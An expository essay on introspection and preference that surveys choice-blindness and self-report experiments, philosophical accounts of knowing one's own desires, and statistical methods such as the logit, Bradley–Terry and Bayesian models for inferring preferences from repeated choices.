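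The preferences in these experiments were also weak. The participants had seen the faces for only a few seconds and had nothing to gain from choosing either one. Someone who has sat at the back table in the same café for years would presumably notice if the waiter led her to a window table and called it her usual one.

Even so, the swaps can have lasting effects. In later experiments, the Lund researchers found that people who had accepted a face they had originally rejected rated it more highly and chose it more often when they saw it again. Because these people didn't know about the card trick that had produced their new preference, they could report the preference, and perhaps even its basis, but not its source.

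### What experts can say about their own judgements

People have little reason to reflect on how they judge stockings or strangers' faces. Researchers have also tested whether people know how much weight they give to different features, such as the price and location of a flat. They ask a person to judge many cases, calculate the weights that best predict her judgements, and compare these with the weights she reports.

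The early results were discouraging. Newell and Shanks describe a study of 13 stockbrokers whose stated weights correlated at only 0.34 with the weights calculated from their decisions. However, the result depends partly on how researchers ask. In another study, doctors decided whether to prescribe drugs for 130 imaginary patients. Ten months later, each doctor saw 12 bar charts of weights, one of them calculated from that doctor's own decisions, and picked the three that looked most familiar. About 48 per cent included their own chart, against the 25 per cent expected from guessing, so the doctors knew more about their own judgement than they could have put into figures unaided.

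Many older studies also assumed that everyone weighs all the features and adds the results. If a stockbroker looks only at earnings, the weights the researcher calculates may be less accurate than the ones the stockbroker reports.

### A hundred choices between homes

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, set out to correct this. In the first two of their five studies, people made 100 choices between pairs of imaginary rental homes. A table described each home by nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants in the third study chose between real films, described in the same way, and then had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen. The researchers asked participants at the start to pay attention to how they made their choices, but didn't warn them that they would have to report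 it.

The standard model of such a choice gives each option a value

V = w<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>9</sub>x<sub>9</sub>

where each *x* is the option's score on an attribute and each *w* is the weight the chooser gives to that attribute, from −1 to 1. Suppose a woman gives size a weight of 0.75, the kitchen 0.20 and everything else nothing. Home A scores 0.9 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen, which makes it worth 0.675 + 0.04 = 0.715 to her. Home B scores 0.4 and 0.9, which comes to 0.30 + 0.18 = 0.48. She should prefer A.

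Since people are not perfectly consistent, the model predicts only how likely she is to choose A:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−β(V<sub>A</sub> − V<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

β measures how closely her choices follow the values. She chooses at random if β is 0, and chooses A about 72 per cent of the time if it is 4.

Morris and colleagues also allowed for three shortcuts. People may decide by a single attribute. They may give equal weight to every attribute they consider, in which case the woman in our example would choose B, by 1.3 to 1.1. Or they may note only which home is better on each attribute, not by how much. Alone or combined, these shortcuts give five methods besides the standard one. The researchers estimated which method and weights best accounted for each person's 100 choices. Only about 40 per cent of people used the standard method, which earlier studies had assumed for everyone.

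The participants then rated how much they had cared about each attribute. They also read descriptions of the shortcuts and said which ones they had used.

| | Homes, first study | Homes, second study | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the analysis | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Average correlation between reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
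| Named their whole method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

The third row matters because about half the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, and someone who cared only about size can easily remember that. But the others did nearly as well. They were less good at describing how they had combined the attributes. Guessing among six methods would be right about 17 per cent of the time, so they clearly knew something, but most people still got at least one shortcut wrong.

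The results surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the homes task to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44 for the weights. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted higher. For the method, they predicted 36 per cent on average, which was almost exactly right.

Individuals' accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than guessing, and nothing the researchers measured explained much of the variation. People who considered themselves insightful were no more accurate than the rest.

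This design also answers the objection about groups. Each person made 100 choices in which size, traffic and the other attributes varied, and the researchers compared her report only with her own choices.

### Deciders against paid observers

By Nisbett and Wilson's standard, even a correlation of 0.86 is not evidence of introspection until outsiders have tried the same task. A person might choose without any insight, then look back and notice that she nearly always took the bigger home.

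In the last two of the five studies, Morris and colleagues therefore paired 421 new observers with earlier participants, the deciders. The five studies had 1,144 participants in total, 723 of them deciders. Each observer saw all 100 of one decider's choices and then estimated that person's weights and method. The researchers paid observers, but not deciders, more for accurate answers. This was a much harder test for the deciders than Nisbett and Bellows's, because the outsiders in that study had only a brief general description to go on.

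The deciders' average correlation was higher than the observers' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, which puts the observers at roughly 0.63 and 0.32. Deciders were also 24 to 35 per cent more likely to name the whole method correctly. The observers still did fairly well on homes, so anyone could infer much of what a person can say about her choices. But the deciders had some further source of information, which Morris and colleagues think was probably introspection.

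The researchers acknowledge that a decider may instead have remembered looking for a flat in the past, or already known that she hates small rooms. They checked for this and found that people with more experience of choosing homes or films did not give more accurate reports, and that observers did no better when they resembled their decider in characteristics such as age and background. The second check is weak because two women of the same age in the same city can have quite different ideas about themselves.

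In 1977, Nisbett and Wilson had suggested a better control, asking people for their weights *before* they see the options. If a person's forecast were as accurate as her later report, she could have given the report without observing anything about her choices. Morris and colleagues asked only afterwards. They propose a different test, in which a subtle visual cue would change people's choices in ways they wouldn't expect. If people could report that change, their accuracy would be hard to explain without introspection.

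### Labelled attributes and unexplained weights

The deciders' success is easier to reconcile with the stocking study than it first appears. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be accurate when the real influences on a choice are noticeable and plausible. A column marked "size" in a table about homes meets both conditions, unlike the position of a stocking, which meets neither. But Nisbett and Wilson did not expect deciders to beat observers who had seen every choice.

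Outside the laboratory, few options come with their attributes listed. Morris and colleagues think it plausible that people are less aware of an attribute's influence when nobody has spelled it out. The woman in the café has never seen a chart scoring each seat for quiet, warmth and distance from the door. She would have to pick out these features herself before she could say how much each mattered. She also probably hasn't been paying attention to how she chooses, whereas the deciders were instructed to.

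The deciders reported what they based their choices on, but Morris and colleagues didn't ask how anyone had come to care about size or traffic. A man might correctly report that traffic strongly influenced his choice without knowing whether this came from a childhood beside a main road or a bad night's sleep the week before. He might not have cared about traffic at all until he saw it listed in the table.

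## Working out one's own wants from one's reactions

In the study by Morris and colleagues, people who chose between homes described their choices better than observers who had seen every choice. A person may have some direct way of knowing what she wants, or she may work it out much as an observer would but with more evidence, because she also notices the feelings and images that come to her while she chooses. Philosophers have debated this mostly using examples of everyday wants, such as wanting a drink or a second child.

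### Katherine and the second child

Lawlor (2009), in *Knowing What One Wants*, describes a young woman, Katherine, who is watching her son sleep when she hears the words "have another" in her head. They startle her, and she can't tell whether they answer a question she has been considering or only raise it. She then begins to notice other reactions. She lingers over the memory of how a newborn feels in her arms as she puts away clothes her son has outgrown, and she feels something that could be envy when an acquaintance says she is pregnant.

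Lawlor calls what Katherine does next *causal self-interpretation*. It goes roughly like this:

1. She notices the promptings: the words, the memories, the pang.
2. She asks what is causing them. Her question is "Why do I keep thinking about this?", not whether it would be reasonable to think about it.
3. She tries out an answer, "I think I want another child", both in imagination and in small ways in what she does, such as not giving the baby clothes away yet.
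4. She sees whether the answer holds. If she catches herself objecting, "No, that's not it", she goes back to the promptings.

Re-examining one's reactions can change the conclusion. Katherine may notice that every child she imagines is like the son she has, and that she would love to keep him at this age. In that case, she wants to raise her son over again more than she wants a second child.

Lawlor gives two signs that an answer is right. The first is that the answer explains why Katherine's mind keeps returning to babies. The second is that once she accepts it, she feels hope or anticipation and asks "how might we?" instead of "do I want this?" Lawlor does not think these signs are conclusive, because some people are so uncomfortable not knowing what they want that they cling to the first answer they come up with and learn to live with it.

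This account explains why finding out what one wants can take months and still go wrong. Its weak point is the second step, because the same promptings can have other causes. Plenty of people enjoy remembering their school days without wanting to go back, and Katherine may envy only the attention her acquaintance gets. Lawlor answers that Katherine has to explain all her promptings together, so if what she took for envy turns out to be something else, the desire becomes less believable too. Lawlor also suggests that desires produce images because a vivid image holds a person's attention, and people are more likely to satisfy a desire that holds their attention. She admits that this is speculation, but the inference needs some link between desires and images.

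Even if Katherine is right, she has found only the desire that causes her daydreams, not the source of that desire. The source might be a childhood in a large family or a friend's new baby, and she may not be able to tell from the daydreams.

### Brown bread and gin

The psychologist Daryl Bem gave behaviour a much larger role in his self-perception theory, which he set out at length in 1972. According to the theory, people learn about their own attitudes partly by observing what they do and the circumstances in which they do it. When the inner signs are weak or ambiguous, people are in much the same position as an onlooker. A man who has never thought about whether he likes brown bread may conclude that he must, since he is always eating it. The woman in the café reasons in the same way when she recalls sitting at the back table every morning for a month.

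Bem's theory suits habits like these. It helps Katherine less, because she has not yet done anything about a second child. Lawlor also points out that a thirsty person doesn't have to see her hand reach for the glass to know she wants a drink. Behaviour alone can't explain the choosers' advantage in the homes study either. Bem can reply that the choosers' inner signs were not weak, but then those signs explain the advantage, at least in part.

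The philosopher Quassim Cassam extends Lawlor's account to the most ordinary wants. In *What Do You Really Want?*, an essay in The Philosophers' Magazine, he imagines a diner who tells the waiter he wants a gin and tonic. The diner would say he just knows what he wants. Cassam suggests that the diner pictures the drink or remembers last night's, notices how this makes him feel, and infers that he wants one, so quickly that he is barely aware of making an inference. This would explain how he can be wrong, as when the drink arrives and he realises it isn't what he wanted.

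Cassam's best example is from Proust. Marcel believes that he no longer loves Albertine until he hears that she has gone, when his anguish makes him realise that he still does. The gap between evidence and conclusion is clear, because Marcel has to work out what his anguish means. Such a gap is hard to find in the gin example. If the feeling that the diner notices is already an urge to drink gin, he has nothing left to infer. Lawlor is more cautious and allows that people may know some simple desires without inference, such as wanting to be over the flu.

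Another philosopher, Peter Carruthers, holds that people interpret themselves with the same mental faculty they use to interpret others, drawing on their behaviour, inner speech and mental images. His view is a good explanation of choice blindness, in which people fluently explain choices they never made. The gin example is a difficulty for his view too. The homes study doesn't show whether he is right or people know their preferences directly, because Morris and colleagues did not record the thoughts and feelings from which the choosers might have inferred their preferences.

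### Looking at the options instead

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to look for one's wants by attending to one's own mind. On *transparency* accounts, a person finds out what she wants by thinking about the thing she might want, much as she finds out whether she believes there is coffee in the cupboard by thinking about the cupboard.

In *Knowing What I Want*, Byrne imagines a friend asking whether he wants to eat at the sushi bar across town or the Indian restaurant across the street. He thinks about the food, the décor and the journey rather than facts about his own mind. He then follows the rule that if an option is desirable, he should believe that he wants it.

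Byrne uses "desirable" to mean something like pleasant or attractive. He first considers a rule about the *best* option but rejects it because of two examples about choosing where to have dinner. In the first, an Indian restaurant and a sushi restaurant both appeal to him, and he knows he wants the sushi too, even though the Indian is slightly better. In the second, he dislikes both cuisines and his friend. He doesn't want to go to the Indian restaurant, but going is the best option because the friend would otherwise take offence and refuse to publish his poetry, and he goes only for that reason.

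Byrne says he is concerned with desire, not preference, but the rule he rejects works rather well for preferences. In the pleasant dinner example, he prefers the Indian restaurant, though he wants both. In the dull dinner example, he prefers going over offending his friend, at least if a preference is a ranking that takes everything into account. So someone who asks herself which option is best may learn what she prefers in this sense, even when she doesn't want any of them.

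Byrne's rule works because people mostly want what they find desirable. His hardest case is a man lying miserably on the sofa who knows that a bike ride in the sun would cheer him up, but also knows that he doesn't want to go. If he followed the rule, he would wrongly conclude that he wants to go. Byrne replies that the man has other evidence. He intends to stay where he is, he sees nothing good about staying, and the bicycle is ready, so if he wanted to go, he would be going. This reply is sensible, but an observer could reach the same conclusion in much the same way.

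Lauren Ashwell, a critic of such accounts, gives further counterexamples in *Knowing Our Desires*. Burning the family photographs would keep her warm on a cold night, which is a reason to do it, but she knows she has no desire to. She may also want another glass of wine while judging it a bad idea. She therefore considers a better version of transparency, in which people infer what they want from how attractive a thing *looks* to them. The wine looks good to her despite her judgement, while exercise doesn't, although her doctor, her friends and the New York Times all recommend it.

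Ashwell rejects this version too, partly because, as Berridge's work suggests, a thing may look delightful to someone who feels no motivation to get it. To know whether she wants the wine, she has to notice whether she feels drawn to it, and that means paying attention to herself. Her other objection is that children understand by about two and a half that different people want different things, before they understand that people's beliefs differ. If they learned their wants from how good things looked, we would expect them to assume that everyone wanted the same things.

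Ashwell concludes that people need to pay attention to themselves as well as to the option. Lawlor describes a similar approach in practice. A woman suggests a trip to the beach to herself and notices that the idea doesn't excite her, which suggests that she doesn't want to go. This inference is uncertain, because she may only be thinking that she doesn't have time.

### Making up one's mind

Richard Moran thinks that people who treat their reactions as evidence of what they want leave out something essential. As Lawlor explains his view, a rational person answers "do I want this?" by asking whether it is worth wanting. She weighs the reasons and decides, and she knows what she wants because she has just decided it.

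Moran accepts that people can learn what they want from evidence, but denies that this is the ordinary kind of self-knowledge. Suppose a therapist convinces a woman that she wants revenge, although she sees no reason for it. She may be right to believe the therapist, but the desire still feels like somebody else's. The case is persuasive because more evidence would not supply what she lacks.

The view is harder to apply to Cassam's diner once his doctor has told him to drink less. He has a good reason not to want a gin and tonic, but he wants one anyway. If he consulted only his reasons, he would give the waiter a prudent but false answer. Lawlor argues that Moran confuses the question of what a person wants with the question of what she should want. Katherine could decide against a second child because she can't afford one, and still want one.

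Lawlor's distinction matters to anyone trying to discover a long-standing preference. Deliberation ends in a commitment, which may be a good guide to what a person does next but isn't evidence of what moved her in the past. Suppose a man has taken the aisle seat for twenty years and decides, on reflection, that the window is better. He may well sit by the window from now on, but he still doesn't know what drew him to the aisle.

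### Reasons that change the choice

Thinking about reasons can also lead people to choose things they later like less. In an experiment Wilson, Lisle and colleagues reported in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993), 43 women students looked at five posters. Two were paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, such as a photograph of a cat perched on a rope. About half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the rest wrote about their studies and career plans. Each student then chose a poster to take home while the experimenter was out of the room.

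Of the 21 students who had not given reasons, 20 took an art poster (95 per cent), compared with 14 of the 22 who had given reasons (64 per cent). About 25 days later, an experimenter telephoned the students and asked, among other things, whether they had hung the poster, how much they liked it and what they would sell it for. On a combined scale with an average of about zero, the students who had not given reasons scored 0.26 and the others scored −0.26.

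Wilson and colleagues think it is easy to say what is good about a poster of a cat on a rope but hard to explain the appeal of a Monet. The students gave an average of 1.95 reasons for liking each humorous poster and 0.92 for disliking it. Their ratings of the posters then closely matched the reasons they had given, with an average correlation of 0.93. Once they got home, they presumably stopped analysing the posters and returned to their usual taste.

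This explanation doesn't fit all the results. If giving reasons did harm only by steering students to the wrong poster, those who gave reasons and still took an art poster should have been as happy as those who took one without giving reasons. The first group scored −0.10 and the second 0.23. The groups were small, so the difference may be chance, but perhaps analysing a picture spoils it a little even when it doesn't change the choice. The researchers also didn't ask the students what they thought of the posters before the students wrote their reasons, so they inferred that an earlier taste had returned by comparing the two groups.

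The harm seemed to fall mainly on students who had taken few art courses. Wilson and colleagues stress that they are not criticising self-reflection in general, and cite earlier evidence that people who merely focus on their feelings do not change their attitudes in the same way. So Katherine may be safe while she only notices her pang of envy, and at more risk when she asks what explains it. The results are a bigger problem for Byrne and Moran, because weighing an option's good and bad points is much like what the reason-givers did. If the option's appeal is hard to describe, people may leave it out.

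Self-study can also help to sustain a desire. A 2022 argument against accounts that rely on inference alone, such as Lawlor's and Byrne's, begins with the fact that desires change. Katherine might correctly conclude on Monday that she wants another child and no longer want one by Friday. But by attending to the desire and imagining its fulfilment in detail, she helps to sustain it, so it is not just luck if her conclusion stays true.

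That is reassuring for Katherine, who needs to know what she will want next year. It is less useful if she wants to know what she wanted before she began to wonder. Months of picturing a baby might create a desire, not just sustain one she already had. Her conclusion would then be correct, but only because picturing a baby had made it true, and she may not be able to tell from her present feelings whether the desire was there before.

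### The feeling of having a preference

Katherine stops searching when an answer feels right. But people can feel that they have a preference, or ought to be able to form one, even before seeing the options. Sela and Simonson (2025) study this feeling in *The feeling of preference* and argue that it encourages people to pick a side instead of settling for a compromise.

In one of their studies, 87 students chose a free pen. One pen wrote very smoothly but held little ink, another held a lot but wrote less smoothly, and a third was in between. Before choosing, some students described an occasion, unrelated to pens, when their beliefs or principles had strongly influenced what they did. One had returned a phone left on a train. The others listed everything they had drunk in the past day. The middle pen was chosen by 65.9 per cent of the students who had listed drinks, but only 41.9 per cent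 of those who had recalled acting on principle.

Recalling a principled decision might still have reminded the students of something they cared about in a pen. Sela and Simonson therefore repeated the study with "skimbles", invented products that varied in "atmority" and "predorsity", about which nobody could have had a lasting preference. Again, fewer people chose the middle option after recalling a principled decision (64.1 per cent against 82.2, and 80.6 against 89.5 in a further study). Both differences narrowly missed statistical significance, so the effect may be weak or absent.

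In the further study, people also picked the statement that best described their reason for choosing. After recalling a principled decision, 44.4 per cent said they had a vague intuition that their option was better or that one attribute mattered more, compared with 31.4 per cent of the others. Sela and Simonson take this as evidence that a feeling of preference led to the bolder choices. But they asked for the reason after the choice, so a woman who had just picked the skimble with the most atmority might have concluded that she must care about atmority, as Bem would expect.

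People who had recalled acting on principle were no more certain of their choices than the rest. So the feeling of having a preference, if it is real, differs from confidence, and a person can't tell that it is misleading her by checking how sure she is. This doesn't mean such feelings are usually wrong. Someone who has bought pens for thirty years has had many chances to form a preference, so her feeling that she has one deserves more trust than the same feeling about skimbles.

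### Approving one's own profile

Another way to use people's knowledge of themselves is to infer their preferences from their choices and ask them whether the result is right. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) did this with 449 people who chose between films and 450 who judged which of two actions in a moral dilemma was more ethical or understandable. Each person made 20 choices.

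A language model first drew up ten features for each topic, such as emotional depth and humour for films. A statistical model then used these features to infer what each person cared about. Models that used the features predicted choices better than models restricted to ten arbitrary combinations of the same data, by 6.8 percentage points for films and 8.1 for dilemmas.

After each choice, some participants saw three inferences, for instance that they loved emotional films, and could affirm or remove each one. Others could move each inference to a different level, from "skip" to "love". At the end, both groups used a six-point scale to compare two profiles of themselves, one inferred from their choices alone and one that also used their answers. The researchers separately tested how much the answers improved predictions of choices not yet given to the model. In the table, positive numbers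 favour the model that used the answers.

| | Films | Moral dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Affirm or remove: change in accuracy | −0.7 points | +4.5 points |
| Affirm or remove: preference for the profile | +1.07 | +0.47 |
| Change the level: change in accuracy | +2.6 points | +2.3 points |
| Change the level: preference for the profile | +1.37 | +0.64 |

People who affirmed or removed inferences about films clearly preferred the profile that used their answers, although those answers did not improve prediction. The comparison is inexact because participants saw profiles made with the original settings, while Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated accuracy with settings they chose afterwards. Still, people can evidently prefer a description that predicts their choices no better than the one they reject.

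A profile that incorporates a woman's corrections should look right to her, because it repeats what she has said about herself. Her answers may also add little information beyond her choices. If she has just picked a sad film and reads on the screen that she loves emotional depth, she can agree just by thinking of that film, a choice the model has already recorded.

That can't be the full explanation, because the same kind of answer improved predictions for moral dilemmas. There, people's answers must have contained information that 20 of their choices had not provided. The answers helped most when the model had data on only a few choices, and helped less as it was given more. An endorsement is therefore best treated as a stated preference, which is useful when there is little behavioural evidence and open to correction when there is more.

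People can also endorse only the inferences on the list. If a man chooses films for a quality that the language model left out, he can affirm and remove inferences without discovering it, and his answers will not show how he came to care about it. A harder test of the inferences he does affirm would be to show him a profile inferred from a stranger's choices and tell him it was his own. If he approved of that profile just as readily, his approval would show only that it was plausible.

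## From repeated choices to a preference: the inference step by step

A statistical model produced the profiles in the study by Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas from only 20 choices per person. A waiter who has watched a customer for a month makes a similar inference in his head. Both inferences require checking that the choices are consistent, allowing for occasional mistakes, and finding the preference that best explains the choices.

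### Choices that fit a single ranking

Suppose a host offers a guest tea or coffee on one day, coffee or cocoa on the next, and tea or cocoa on the third. She can respond in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways, and six of these fit a ranking of the three drinks. For instance, if she takes tea over coffee, coffee over cocoa and tea over cocoa, she ranks tea first and cocoa last. The other two are *cycles*, such as taking tea over coffee, coffee over cocoa and cocoa over tea. No ranking can produce a cycle, because tea would have to be both above cocoa and below it.

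Cycles can be longer when there are more options, but if the guest has chosen from every possible pair, an observer only needs to check the options three at a time. Pfefferle, Talbot and colleagues explain why in *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* (2025). Suppose she takes A over B, B over C, C over D and D over A. If she also takes C over A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If she takes A over C, then A, C and D form one.

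Passing this test means little when there are only a few options. If a guest tossed a coin for each pair, her choices would fit some ranking of three drinks in six cases out of eight. With five drinks and ten pairs, her choices would fit a ranking about 12 per cent of the time, and with seven drinks and 21 pairs, about once in 400. Economists who test shopping records have the same difficulty. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) notes that the power to detect inconsistency varies from shopper to shopper because each faces different budgets. If a shopper's income rises while prices stay the same, and she always spends all of it, nothing she buys can contradict her earlier choices.

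Indifference is a harder problem. As Chambers, Echenique and Lambert point out in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (2019), complete indifference fits any behaviour, including cycles, since someone who doesn't care may take anything. To infer a preference, an observer therefore needs some reason to think the guest cares which drink she gets.

Pfefferle and colleagues tested how common cycles are. They showed people every pair from a set of seven pictures and asked which picture in each pair gave them more positive feelings. Cycles made up 2.8 per cent of triples among 25 people whose pictures ranged from a lake to a scene of war, and 4.4 per cent among 48 people whose pictures were closer in appeal. The researchers also offered pairs of drinks to 11 mice. The mice produced no cycles when the drinks were as different as almond milk and bitter quinine. When the drinks were water and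 weak solutions of sugar, salt and acid, 31.8 per cent of triples were cycles, not far from the 25 per cent that random choices would produce. Most of these cycles probably came from mice that hardly cared which drink they got, rather than from truly circular preferences.

### Slips and changes of mind

A single slip can create a cycle. If the guest ranks tea first and cocoa last but absent-mindedly takes the cocoa on the third day, her choices no longer fit any ranking. The host can offer each pair many times and see which drink she usually takes, but he then needs a standard for deciding when her choices are too inconsistent.

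In a commentary, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) criticise *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, a study by Kalenscher and colleagues, for measuring inconsistency with an index that is not based on any model of how choices vary. They reclassified the study's participants using two established models. *Weak stochastic transitivity* requires that someone who chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, also chooses A over C at least half the time. The *random preference model* lets a person's ranking change from one occasion to the next, as long as they have a transitive ranking on each occasion.

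The two models can lead to different conclusions about the same person. Suppose the guest has three equally common moods. She ranks the drinks tea, coffee, cocoa in the first; cocoa, tea, coffee in the second; and coffee, cocoa, tea in the third. She will then choose tea over coffee, coffee over cocoa, and cocoa over tea, each two times in three. Her usual choices form a cycle, although her ranking is consistent in every mood. Her moods play the same role as the members of Guala's hiring committee.

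The host could not tell her apart from a guest who has one circular preference and sometimes makes mistakes. *Nontransitive Preferences and Stochastic Rationalizability* (2023) establishes a general equivalence of this kind and concludes that researchers need another source of data to distinguish the two. Here, the host could ask the guest what mood she is in. A recurring cycle can also be useful evidence, because it sometimes reveals a preference that the chooser does not act on in simpler comparisons.

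### Measuring the strength of a preference

The most common way of allowing for noise is the *logit rule*, the formula that Morris and colleagues used for choices between homes. With u for an option's *utility*, a number that represents how strongly the agent favours it, the rule is

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>u(b) − u(a)</sup>)

An observer can use the rule in reverse, to estimate the difference in utility from how often the agent chooses a:

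| How often the agent takes a over b | Implied gap, u(a) − u(b) |
|---|---|
| 5 times in 10 | 0 |
| 6 times in 10 | 0.4 |
| 9 times in 10 | 2.2 |
| 99 times in 100 | 4.6 |

For Patient B, who took the sugar water in 18 of 19 trials, the estimated utility gap is about 2.9. Only the gap is meaningful, because adding 5 to both utilities would leave every choice probability unchanged. It measures the strength of the preference relative to the noise in the choices, not an amount of pleasure. A careful chooser with a mild preference and a careless one with a strong preference may therefore both choose option a nine times in ten.

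When there are many options, statisticians call the same rule the *Bradley–Terry model*. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo devised it in the 1920s to rate chess players, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth recount in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023). In this model the odds multiply, so the host can predict how often the guest will choose one drink over another without having offered her that pair. If her odds of choosing tea over coffee are 3 to 1, and coffee over cocoa 2 to 1, then her odds of choosing tea over cocoa should be 6 to 1, which means she should choose tea about 86 per cent of the time.

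The model describes all 21 pairs of seven pictures with only six numbers, the gaps between successive scores. When Pfefferle and colleagues calculated scores from people's choices, the order closely matched the ratings that about 100 other people had given the same pictures, with rank correlations of 0.96 for the more varied set and 0.86 for the other.

*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes two of the model's limits. The comparisons must link all the options, so a host who offers drinks only against drinks and cakes only against cakes can't put drinks and cakes on one scale. The model also cannot represent a cycle, however regular. Hamilton and colleagues add that it needs some trials in which the usual favourite loses. If B had taken the sugar water in all 19 trials, no finite gap would have fitted best, because a larger one would always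 have fitted slightly better. For the most reliable preferences, choices therefore show the direction but set no upper limit on the strength.

### When the usual choice is not the preferred one

The logit rule assumes that only the gap in utility affects how consistently people choose. But some pairs are easier to compare than others. Nearly everyone would take £10.01 over £10, which under the rule implies a large gap in utility, though hardly anyone cares about a penny. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) describes weaker models that keep a utility for each option but let some comparisons be harder than others. They fit more patterns of choice but reveal less about how strong a preference is.

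Even the inferred direction of a preference depends on an assumption about noise. Suppose a woman cycles to work on the six mornings in ten that are dry and takes the bus on the four that are wet. She favours the bicycle by 1 unit of utility on dry mornings and the bus by 4 units on wet ones. On average she favours the bus, by 4 × 0.4 − 1 × 0.6 = 1 unit, but an observer who counted her journeys without knowing about the weather would conclude that she preferred the bicycle.

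Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, prove that this problem is general: without assumptions about noise, choosing one option more than half the time does not show that it has the higher utility. They propose using the time people take to decide. People generally decide faster when the gap is large, so the woman should choose the bus quickly on wet mornings and hesitate on dry ones. Suppose someone chooses a with probability p, which is more than half. An observer can infer that b is not the better option if, at every time t,

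share of b choices made by time t ≤ p / (1 − p) × share of a choices made by time t

For the cyclist, p / (1 − p) is 1.5. If she made all her bus decisions but only half her bicycle decisions within two seconds, the condition fails (1 is more than 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75), so the observer shouldn't conclude that she prefers the bicycle. The method still assumes that stronger preferences produce faster choices, but this assumption is easier to check than the shape of the noise.

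People can also use hesitation as evidence of a preference, though not very well. In *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone*, Bavard, Stuchlý and colleagues (2024) recorded 16 people dividing points between themselves and someone else. Another 46 people then watched the decisions and estimated how each person preferred to divide the points. When they saw the choices, their final estimates correlated at 0.84 with the real preferences. When they saw only the options and how long each decision took, the correlation was 0.41. When they saw both the choices and the times, it was 0.84 again, so decision speed was informative on its own but didn't noticeably improve estimates when the choices were visible.

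### The diner at the corner table

These methods show which options someone prefers, but not which of their features matter. For that, an observer can begin with several possible explanations and ask how likely each one makes the choices he has seen. Psychologists call this *inverse decision-making*, because it takes a rule that leads from preferences to choices and runs it backwards. The calculation uses Bayes's rule:

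P(preference given choice) = P(choice given preference) × P(preference) / P(choice)

Suppose a diner always takes the corner table, which is quiet, well lit and against a wall. None of the other tables has any of these features. The waiter assumes that the diner prefers the table because of one of the three features and, having no reason to favour any of them, gives each a probability of 1/3. He also assumes that the diner chooses a table with the preferred feature over one without it with probability 0.9, and that if two tables don't differ in that feature, the diner chooses each with probability 0.5.

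The waiter watches the diner take the corner table on ten evenings. If he chooses tables for quiet, the probability of these ten choices is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.35, and it is the same if he chooses for light or for the wall. All three explanations therefore keep a probability of 1/3, and a hundred more such evenings would not change that. The features are *confounded*, meaning that they always occur together in the options the waiter has seen.

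Then, on two evenings, other people are sitting at the corner table, so the diner has to choose another. On the first evening, he takes a noisy table against the wall over a quiet one in the middle of the room, and the two are equally well lit. On the second, he takes a dim table against the wall over a bright one in the middle, and the two are equally quiet.

| | Quiet | Light | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
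| Probability after ten evenings in the corner | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Chance of taking the wall over quiet, if this is the basis | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Probability after that evening | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Chance of taking the wall over light, if this is the basis | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Probability after both evenings | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.89 |

To get the third row, the waiter multiplies each probability in the first row by the chance below it, then divides by the sum of these products, which is 0.5. For the wall, this gives 0.33 × 0.9 / 0.5 = 0.60. He does the same with the next evening.

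He thus learned more about the basis from two evenings when the features occurred separately than from ten when they occurred together. Varied circumstances matter more than repetition for discovering a basis, so the two evenings also had to differ from each other. If the diner had chosen the wall over quiet both times, the wall explanation would have reached only 0.76, because neither evening would have tested light directly.

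The ten identical evenings could still have helped the waiter judge whether the diner had a preference at all. If the diner had none and picked at random between the corner and one other free table, the probability of ten evenings in the corner would have been about 0.001. Any of the three preferences makes them some 350 times more likely. Repeated choices are good evidence that a preference exists, even when they don't show which feature the person prefers.

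The figure of 0.89 depends on the list of explanations the waiter began with. Someone sitting against a wall can usually see the door, and the diner may care about that. If the waiter adds this as a fourth explanation, and both wall tables had a view of the door, the wall and the view end up at 0.47 each. The diner might also want a combination, such as a wall and enough light to read by. The figure also depends on the assumed choice rule. With 0.7 in place of 0.9, the same two evenings would raise the wall to only 0.62, and in practice the waiter doesn't know which number is right.

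Even if the diner does choose tables for the wall, the source of that preference remains unknown. He may have had his bag stolen from behind his chair, or he may have felt uneasy in open rooms since he was a child. Either would lead him to the same tables, so the waiter can't tell which is true by watching where he sits. The diner may not know either. He could learn that he prefers the wall as the waiter did, by trying different tables and noticing which ones he avoids, but this would not tell him how the preference began.

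### What forgone options add

The options a person turns down are as much evidence of her preferences as the one she takes. Even small children seem to understand this. *A rational model of preference learning and choice prediction by children* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues) discusses an experiment in which three- and four-year-olds watched a puppet called Squirrel take five red discs out of a box of toys. For some children, the box held only red discs. For others, blue flowers made up either half or 82 per cent of the toys. The children then gave Squirrel the toy they thought he liked, choosing from a red disc, a blue flower and a yellow cylinder.

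Over two rounds, the children chose the disc an average of 0.96 times when the box had held only discs, 1.29 times when it was half flowers, and 1.67 times when it was mostly flowers. Squirrel had taken the same five discs each time, but the more flowers he passed over, the more the children thought he liked discs. Choosing at random would have produced an average of 0.67, so the children inferred some liking even when the box held only discs. Lucas and colleagues suggest that the children thought Squirrel could have done something other than take discs.

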